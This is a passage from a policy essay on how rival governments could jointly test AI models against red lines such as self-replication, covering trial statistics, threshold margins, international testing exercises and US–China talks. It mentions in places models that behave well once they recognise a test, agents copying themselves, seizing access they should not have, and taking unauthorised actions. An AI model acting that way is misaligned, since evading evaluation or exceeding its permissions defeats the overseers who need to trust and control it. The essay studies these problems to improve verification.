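Suppose a model does something forbidden in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can rule out any *p* that would make such a run very unlikely, and they usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

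*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

| Clean trials in a row | Highest rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In Fudan's larger study, 21 of the 32 models did not copy themselves in any of their ten trials. Any one of them could still have a true success rate of 26%. Fourteen trials without a success would have been enough to rule out a rate of 20%.

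Whether a 1% rate is tolerable depends on how often someone tries. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at 1% each has a 63% chance of at least one success. Low rates matter even more for propensities, because a popular agent may run a million tasks a day. If it seizes access it shouldn't have in one task in 10,000, it will do so about 100 times a day, and testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out such a rate. For a capability, drafters can often set the threshold at a success rate of 10% or 20%, which testers can check with a few dozen trials.

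### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of real tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that testers usually write their prompts from a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others too. The standard correction, which is only approximate, divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 trials give about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. The highest rate still possible then rises from 1% to about 3.3%.

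An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again without knowing what the first person learned. The problem is more extreme when a model detects the test once and behaves well from then on, because 30,000 trials may then reveal little more than one would.

Even independent trials cover only the kind of attempt the testers made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing a success rate for single attempts with one for the best of several.

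Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows how easily that distinction gets lost. According to Kaur, the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed standard. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were that bad, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would see a bad response.

### The evidential ceiling

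Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable, within a fixed testing budget. If a risky model misbehaves at rate *p*<sub>u</sub> and an acceptable one at the lower rate *p*<sub>s</sub>, then *n* clean trials multiply the odds that the model is risky by

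Λ = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a regulator considers the two hypotheses equally likely before testing a model on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the hypothesized failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run cuts the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts the probability only to about 44%.

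The same formula gives the rarest behaviour that a given budget can deal with. To multiply the odds by a factor *τ* with at most *N* trials, the risky rate must be at least about

*p*<sub>min</sub> = −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)],

where *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the risky one. With 100,000 trials and *r* = 0.5, testers cannot even halve the odds if the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is that rare, only that nobody has ruled it out.

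Kaur then checked eight existing test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items.

| True rate of harm | Clean trials needed to keep the chance of a miss below 5% | Suites large enough | Chance that AdvBench finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | None | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | None | 95% |

The audit compares the suites by size and does not assess their quality. Its harm rates are assumptions, and the suites serve different purposes. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The mathematics is also old, as Kaur acknowledges. Still, a developer can use the table before a test to see what claims a clean result would support.

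One reproducible success is far stronger evidence about whether a model can do something than any number of failures. Kaur's finding about clean runs is consistent with this because it concerns how often a model misbehaves. At a 1% rate and 520 prompts, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so both results point towards the safer hypothesis.

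Improving a test can add more evidence than enlarging it. Suppose an expert team would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with AdvBench-style prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 0.1% rate. If the team also breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure is much weaker evidence. To estimate how often a team would break a risky model, testers need a positive control, which is a model they know has the capability. Almost no laboratory reports this rate. For self-copying, Qwen2.5-72B would be a convenient control. If a laboratory's setup cannot get it to replicate on an easy version of the test, the laboratory's clean results for other models are weak evidence.

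### How many people an uplift trial needs

Trials with people need far larger numbers than many laboratories can manage. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model, and testers want to detect a rise to 30%. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the size of each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

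The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two groups. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small effects takes very large groups. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people per group.

The Boston trial, the largest of its kind, had groups of 76 and 77 people. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual rates were around 6%, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues split its 57 novices into groups of 10 and 47, and most people in the larger group completed only one task.

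Two groups of 290 would be nearly four times the size of the Boston trial. Each Boston participant had 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial of that length would need about 90,000 hours of laboratory time. Testers can reduce that time by counting the steps each person completes, because someone who fails at the last step then still contributes information. They can also run a pilot to find out how hard each task is, since the Boston team underestimated how many people could grow cells.

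### How far apart to put the yellow and red lines

A yellow line has to be far enough below the red line for people to act before a model crosses the red line. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people know when they are approaching them.

How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. METR tracks progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 capability update. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so at that rate it lasts about seven months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a long-run doubling time of 196.5 days.

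| Red line divided by yellow line | At the long-run pace | At the pace of November 2026 | If the pace doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 8 | 19 months | 11 months | 5.4 months |

The last column is plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

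Drafters can calculate the margin from the time they need. Suppose developers test for biological risk every three months, a laboratory trial takes six months and new safeguards take two. A model could cross the yellow line the day after a test, so the margin must last eleven months. At the current pace, that requires a margin of just over eightfold. For cyberattacks, where the harder test might take one month, a threefold margin would be enough.

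That calculation assumes smooth progress and exact measurements, and neither assumption holds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A single release could therefore have jumped a twofold margin. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a yellow line at 12 hours and a red line at 48, that measurement would have been consistent with a model below both lines or above both.

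METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time hardly changed. This suggests using the trend to set the margin, but being much more cautious when judging which side of a line any one model is on.

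Increasing task length by the same multiple does not always make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are even less regular, and Palisade saw one go from 6% to 81% in nine months. An agreement would do better to fix the margin in months and let experts recalculate the corresponding multiple.

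### False alarms and the burden of proof

A wide margin and a strict test catch more dangerous models, but they also stop more harmless ones. Suppose regulators treat a single failure in 30,000 trials as a crossing, because they want to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. A model with an acceptable rate of 1 in 100,000 would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few failures fixes this, but the testers then need more trials to rule out the same rate.

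Benchmarks can also raise an alarm too early because they are easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. The comparison relies on extrapolation, and office work differs from cyberattacks, but a red line based only on benchmark scores might stop a model long before it could do the damage the red line is meant to prevent.

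The balance between the two errors depends on how bad each one is. In Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as a needless delay, the odds that the model is risky must fall to 1/*L* before release. Starting from even odds and comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, a regulator who sets *L* at 10 needs 458 clean trials, and one who sets it at 100 needs 915. If the rates are ten times lower, the second regulator needs 9,204. A few hundred more trials could therefore satisfy two governments that disagree tenfold about *L*, but a tenfold disagreement about how rare the behaviour is would require thousands more.

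The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which determines what happens when a test is inconclusive. If the red line is a 20% success rate and a model fails all ten trials, a regulator can't show that the model crossed the line, but the developer can't show that it stayed below it either, because the true success rate could be 26%. Under the Beijing rule, the developer has to run more trials or hold the model back.

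The signatories also named "quantitative guarantees" and mathematical proofs as ways for developers to meet the burden. Testing can supply a limited guarantee, such as 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts of a stated type. This guarantee holds only for that type of attempt, and only if the model was not holding back. A mathematical proof would need an exact definition of what must never happen, covering every input and every computer the model might reach, and nobody has such a definition for "copy itself" or "unduly increase its power". Engineers have a better chance of proving something narrower about the software around a model, such as that it cannot open a network connection without a signed approval.

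For behaviour too rare to test, Kaur suggests that developers admit that clean results cannot certify the model and say what other evidence they rely on. Nobody has yet worked out a comparable limit on what can be concluded from most of that other evidence, including expert judgement and studies of a model's internal activity.

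## Running the same test in both countries

Officials in London or Washington can accept a test result from Shanghai only if they know exactly what the laboratory measured and have some reason to believe it reported the result honestly. Officials in Beijing need the same assurances about British and American results. Even friendly governments find it hard to measure the same thing, as three of them discovered in late 2024.

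The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how staff shared code and logs to find out why the scores differed. The institutes had used different methods to pick out the final answer from the model's text, and different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

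The teams' scores on a reading test differed because they ran it differently, not because anyone made a mistake. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompts, and the model scored 82.7. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If the threshold had been 80, only the American team would have reported that the model crossed it.

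### Three joint exercises and no Chinese participant

These institutes belong to a network that now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese body is listed as a participant in any of the network's three joint testing exercises.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and six other members took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

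*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Nine members took part. The United States was not among them, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had built the version of one hacking test that they used.

In one half of the exercise, Singapore ran two agents through 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive data, in each of nine languages including Mandarin. Two AI models and people from the participating institutes then graded the agents' behaviour. The AI judges disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In Mandarin, both AI judges were stricter than the human graders.

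Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. Graders differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have since run their own joint test on data leaks during routine work, partly to investigate such differences.

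In the other half, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on two sets of hacking problems, then changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the prompts nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

The choice of test mattered far more. With the same settings, one model solved 67.5% of the problems in one set and 10.5% in the other.

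Faults in the test computers are a more worrying problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but a laboratory with faulty computers could wrongly report that a dangerous model is safe without intending to deceive anyone.

### When two success rates measure the same thing

A measured success rate estimates an underlying probability. For attacks on a model's safeguards, Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability by the kinds of attempt that matter, the conditions under which someone makes them, and the standard for success. They set two requirements for comparing rates.

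The first, conceptual coherence, means that comparing the underlying probabilities must make sense. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug might look better only because its patients had less time to die, and recruiting more patients would not correct this.

The second is measurement validity, meaning that each laboratory's number must reflect the probability it is supposed to estimate. Suppose a model truly succeeds in 20% of attempts. Shanghai's grader misses a quarter of the successes, so Shanghai reports 15%. London's grader recognizes every success but also counts one in ten failures as a success, so London reports 28%. Running more attempts would make both numbers more precise but would not remove the gap between them.

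The two sides therefore have to settle at least seven things before they start.

| Setting | What both sides write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights file and its numerical precision | A developer could submit one version for testing and release another |
| Tools | The shared toolkit and all software on the test computers | Removing one tool in the third exercise raised a model's use of text 120-fold, which a tight budget would have turned into failures |
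| Attempts and budget | The number of attempts, the limit on text, and whether one success is enough | A model that succeeds 30% of the time passes 83% of the time if it gets five tries |
| Elicitation | Staff time, computing budget and permitted methods | Better prompts and reasoning probably explain most of the nine-point gap on the reading test |
| Language | The language of the tasks, the tools and the grading | One agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language |
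| Scoring | What counts as success, and what happens to refusals and broken runs | A wrong file name in one task caused four of ten attempts to fail |
| Graders | Who grades, how many results people check, and who settles disputes | People and AI judges often disagree |

The network's guidance covers much of this list. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document in July, which gives advice on comparability and improving elicitation step by step. A Chinese laboratory could follow that advice without joining the network, but would have had no part in writing it.

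### A trial round on open-weight models

Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, because both sides can download the same model and neither has to reveal a secret. No government has agreed to a trial round, but one might go like this.

1. A Chinese and a British institute download the same four models, for example Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-5.3 from China, and Llama-3.1-70B and a Mistral model from the West. They check that their files are identical.
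2. They publish the seven settings and the threshold before running anything.
3. Each institute gives every model 50 attempts with the shared toolkit, then 50 with the best tools it can build in four weeks.
4. They exchange the logs from the shared toolkit. Each side's graders score both sets without seeing the other side's marks.
5. They resolve their differences, correct the rules and repeat the test with new tasks.
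6. Once they reach the same verdict on all four models, each side tests closed models at home.

Exchanging logs shows whether the model behaved differently in the two countries or the graders scored it differently. Suppose the test is self-replication, with a red line at ten successes in 50. For the same model, testers in Shanghai report 16 successes and testers in London report six, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The London graders read the Shanghai logs and accept only eight of the 16, because the Shanghai graders had counted a copy as working if it answered a greeting, as the Fudan researchers did, while the London graders required it to complete a small task.

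When the same graders score the results from both countries, the scores are eight and six. Chance easily explains the difference, and both scores are below the red line. If Shanghai's graders had scored both sets of results, the model might have crossed the line in both countries. The two sides still have to choose a definition of "working", but they no longer need to suspect each other's laboratory.

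The institutes should not expect identical scores. Even if two laboratories ran the test perfectly, chance alone could easily make their scores differ by up to 20 percentage points after 50 attempts each.

This kind of calibration has a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiment with helping progress on arms-control agreements.

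A successful trial would show that both institutes are competent, but it would provide little evidence that they are honest, because each knows the other can repeat its test. With closed models, they could not repeat each other's tests. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a method that works on open-weight models could fail on a closed model that is better at recognising tests.

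One partial safeguard is for each institute to test an open-weight model that the other side chooses and whose score is already known. The institute would run this model as a positive control alongside every closed model, and the closed model's result would count only if the control reached its known score.

### Keeping the questions and the weights secret

Closed models create what Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call a mutual privacy problem. The developer wants to hide the weights, while the evaluator needs to know which version it is testing and may want one without safeguards. The evaluator also wants to hide its questions, but the developer usually runs the model on its own servers, where it can record everything the evaluator sends and could train its next model on the questions. This is one reason the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used only their "semi-private"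 questions on OpenAI's o3 and withheld their most closely guarded set.

Some test questions, such as those about making weapons, are dangerous to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold them and instead describe the question set's contents, explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps include some artificial examples. It says they can share more sensitive details with trusted bodies, such as the network's members. A Chinese institute would need a separate agreement to be treated as a trusted body.

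Each side can still prove that it did not change its questions after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. The procedure has four steps:

1. The institute adds a long random number to its question file, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing.
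2. It publishes the fingerprint before the test.
3. It runs the test and reports the score.
4. It shows the file to a few inspectors whom both governments have cleared, and they recompute the fingerprint.

If the revealed questions match the published fingerprint, they have not changed since it was published. The match doesn't show that the questions were fair or that the institute kept them from developers in its own country. An institute could also prepare ten sets of questions, publish a fingerprint for each, and reveal only the most convenient set, so the rules should allow only one published fingerprint per test.

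A fingerprint of the weights identifies a model's version without revealing anything else about the model. It is harder to prove that the model answering the test questions has that fingerprint.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets a more ambitious goal, which Bengio and colleagues call "double-blindness". The evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters, and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs.

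The test could run on a computer with a sealed processing area. The developer loads encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The processor decrypts both only inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases the score with a signed record of both files' fingerprints. Scoring would have to be automatic, or the graders would need to work under the same restrictions.

According to Bengio and colleagues, secure methods for outside testing are known to be possible but have not been fully put into practice. Researchers still have to determine how much access each kind of test needs and build systems that are efficient enough to use.

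China and the United States would also care who makes the processor. If an American company designed it, Chinese officials would have to trust that it does not leak the weights of Chinese models, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese design. Both sides could inspect the design and pay outsiders to find flaws, but a hidden fault in a chip is much harder to find than one in published software.

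### Dong Ting's objection

Even a perfectly secure test could be biased in its choice of questions and thresholds. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes this argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026). She objects that US institutions write most of the standards for judging US companies' products. She thinks terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", because they help determine who gets access to a model and provide a respectable reason for export controls.

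Her example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first offered only to selected institutions. She argues that such access follows political alliances more closely than safety records. In her view, Beijing cannot separate a testing system based on American closed models from the interests of the companies that make them.

She also gives Washington's objection. An open promise to be safe, without outside verification, "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". The two objections reinforce each other. Cold War rivals checked each other because they did not trust each other, and she concludes that cooperation should come before trust.

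Her suspicion has some support. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government body, but a neutral referee would not do it.

Still, American institutions do not control the whole field. Singapore ran much of the network's third exercise with its own software, and Dong herself begins with the British institute's report of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Shanghai AI Laboratory has judged American models by its own yellow lines. Chinese organisations can also have interests in standards. Bucknall and colleagues report that some have promoted international telecommunications standards that favour them, but consider misuse of the process the exception.

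Dong proposes verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Before release, a model would undergo tests that third parties can repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which version ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let outsiders check those facts without seeing the weights.

She concedes that people will still argue about where the red lines should be and where the test data comes from. Joint design can make the argument about data easier to settle, though it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Each side could write half the tasks to an agreed specification, and the institutes could report a score for each half. If Chinese models did much worse on the British half and Western models did much worse on the Chinese half, both sides would have reason to suspect the tasks.

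She also concedes that models change quickly, which is why she wants continuous checks. But repeated testing uses up secret questions, because each test of a closed model on its developer's servers may expose them. A practical compromise would be to run a short test drawn from a large pool after every update and save the sealed questions for major releases. Keeping the two halves of the test separate until a major release would also prevent either government from passing the full set to its own companies.

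The most serious problem she concedes is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Designing the tests jointly does not prevent this, and the records of real use would help only if someone spotted the bad behaviour in them. Her proposal is therefore more convincing for copying and cyberattacks, where a successful attempt leaves evidence that both sides can inspect, than for deception and power-seeking.

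### What rivals can share without loss

Bengio and colleagues describe some safety work as an area of "mutual interest", meaning that competitors can collaborate on it with little risk to themselves. They draw partly on *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). Two of that paper's authors work at Concordia AI in Beijing.

Bucknall and colleagues examine that risk more closely, asking whether working together would advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or allow sabotage. They judge verification methods and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol is mostly a record of what both sides already know, whereas a joint evaluation may require privileged access to models and test systems.

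Elicitation is the most awkward part, because a prompt that brings out a model's full hacking ability in a test can also make the model better at hacking for anyone who learns the prompt. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, was once a useful testing trick, and developers now build it into some products. The British institute would therefore have good reason to hide its best methods from Shanghai. But the criteria for copying and cyberattacks count the higher of two scores, and that score may come from those methods.

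The two sides could share their ordinary testing tools and keep their best methods private, as long as each lets the other inspect the results. If testers in London use secret prompts to get a Chinese model to copy itself, Chinese observers can question the copy and examine the computer it runs on without seeing the prompts. The observers would also have to confirm that nobody in London had installed the copy by hand, for example by supplying the computer themselves and recording everything that reaches it.

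The Open Skies Treaty used a similar arrangement for surveillance flights. Countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The AI equivalent would be a test programme that the host country can examine in advance and that reports only the agreed scores.

Some tests are safer to share than others. Installing a copy on a computer that the testers supply is routine engineering, so it would be a sensible first test in the trial round. Cyberattacks could come next, using invented company networks that reveal nothing about either country's real ones. Biological weapons should probably come last, with each side keeping its hazardous questions private and sharing only harmless laboratory tasks like those in the Boston trial.

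## Who would adopt the criteria and what a crossing would trigger

If a Chinese and a British institute ran the same replication test and agreed that a new model had crossed the red line, neither could stop the developer from releasing it. Their verdict would matter only if someone with authority over the developer had already adopted the criterion and decided what a crossing would trigger. Existing texts and agreements offer four different answers to who that would be and what would follow.

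| Where the rule comes from | What a crossing triggers | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | Suspension of development, deployment or both | The developer | It is voluntary |
| American developers' frameworks | Stronger safeguards and, in many of them, a halt | The developer | The developer can change the threshold |
| Beijing statement | Loss of access to global markets | Other countries | It judges a country's rules, not a particular model |
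| US–China incident channel | An alert to the other government | Both governments | Neither has publicly defined what to report or what happens next |

Suspension gives the most protection, but it also does the most damage if the test was wrong. A developer that only has to add safeguards can keep selling the model, so it has less reason to dispute or hide the result.

The penalty in the Beijing statement could punish the wrong companies. It depends on an audit of national rules, so a careful developer in a country with weak rules could lose its foreign customers while a careless developer elsewhere kept its own. The penalty would also have little effect between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so China has little market access to withdraw from them.

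The European Union is better placed to use this penalty because American and Chinese developers both want European customers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk. The Commission could treat the result of a red-line test as evidence of such a risk without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a test.

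In both the United States and China, the offices that know how to test for these dangers mostly lack the power to stop a release. CAISI, the American centre, was created to test models by voluntary agreement with developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the market because developers must first register it and submit a security assessment, but that assessment mainly covers prohibited content. An agreement would have to name an office on each side that receives the test result and must act on it.

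### Changing a threshold after reaching it

Developers have used their own thresholds for longer than anyone else, and their record is mixed. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without being sure that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same precaution two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level for biological weapons.

But eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, excluding theft by the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if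 a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The timing doesn't prove that either company moved a threshold because a model had reached it. Developers can have good reasons to revise thresholds. Some early ones, such as Magic's score on a programming benchmark, were poor measures of danger. A careful developer that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one, which would then release the dangerous model anyway.

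A company usually learns that a threshold is badly chosen when the threshold is about to cost it money. It then has to judge the threshold while having the most to lose from it. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse, and every company can use the same reasoning about its rivals at the same time.

A shared agreement could allow corrections to a threshold while removing most of the temptation to loosen it to rescue a model that had already failed. A looser threshold could apply only to models whose tests have not begun. For the next model, testers could report the verdict under both the old and the new threshold, and both governments would have to consent before the old one lapsed. Either government could still tighten the threshold at home without asking the other.

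### Where China stands

The Chinese names on the Beijing and Singapore texts are good evidence of what prominent Chinese scientists think. Some of them advise officials, but none can make commitments for the state. Companies and government bodies have made their own statements, which are generally less specific.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body close to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what their systems can do, but they didn't name any capability that would make them stop.

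The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. It brings together institutions such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Foreign institutes can therefore approach it about a joint test. But it is a network of existing bodies and has no authority to halt a release.

Xi Jinping has since made human control of AI a theme of his own. He devoted a speech to it in July 2026 and raised it with President Trump in Washington in September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), in the Chinese account of the meeting Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

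In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The party's vocabulary is now close to the scientists'. The purpose of the Beijing line on copying and self-improvement is roughly to keep AI under human control, and an official who wanted to adopt it could cite Xi in support. But a speech and an essay don't specify what a laboratory should measure, and the Chinese government has not publicly adopted the five lines or a threshold for any of them.

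China also has a different idea of where an agreement should come from. In September, a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether its new AI talks with Washington meant that China was giving up its broader, multilateral approach for a narrow American one about safety alerts. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

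### What the United States proposed and what the talks produced

American policy is harder to describe, because the president and his officials have said different things about it. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the meeting did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

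Four days later, as his summit with Xi began, Trump said he expected no new guardrails on AI. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At first, the summit appeared to have produced none. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement.

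That was out of date within hours, because late that night the White House announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both governments promised another exchange in November, but neither announcement contained a red line. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

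Bessent's agenda for November was more ambitious. He wanted the two sides to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, which would have brought the talks close to the subject of the Beijing statement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed none of this. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

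Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Their governments' accounts of the AI discussion overlap only in part.

| Account | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Xi, in the Chinese summary | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more on safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, in a television interview | Both leaders want "minimum guardrails", which they did not define |
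| Bessent, the next day | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

The Chinese summary, from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. Trump's remarks come from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by BigGo Finance, a market-news site and a weaker source. On the same day, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

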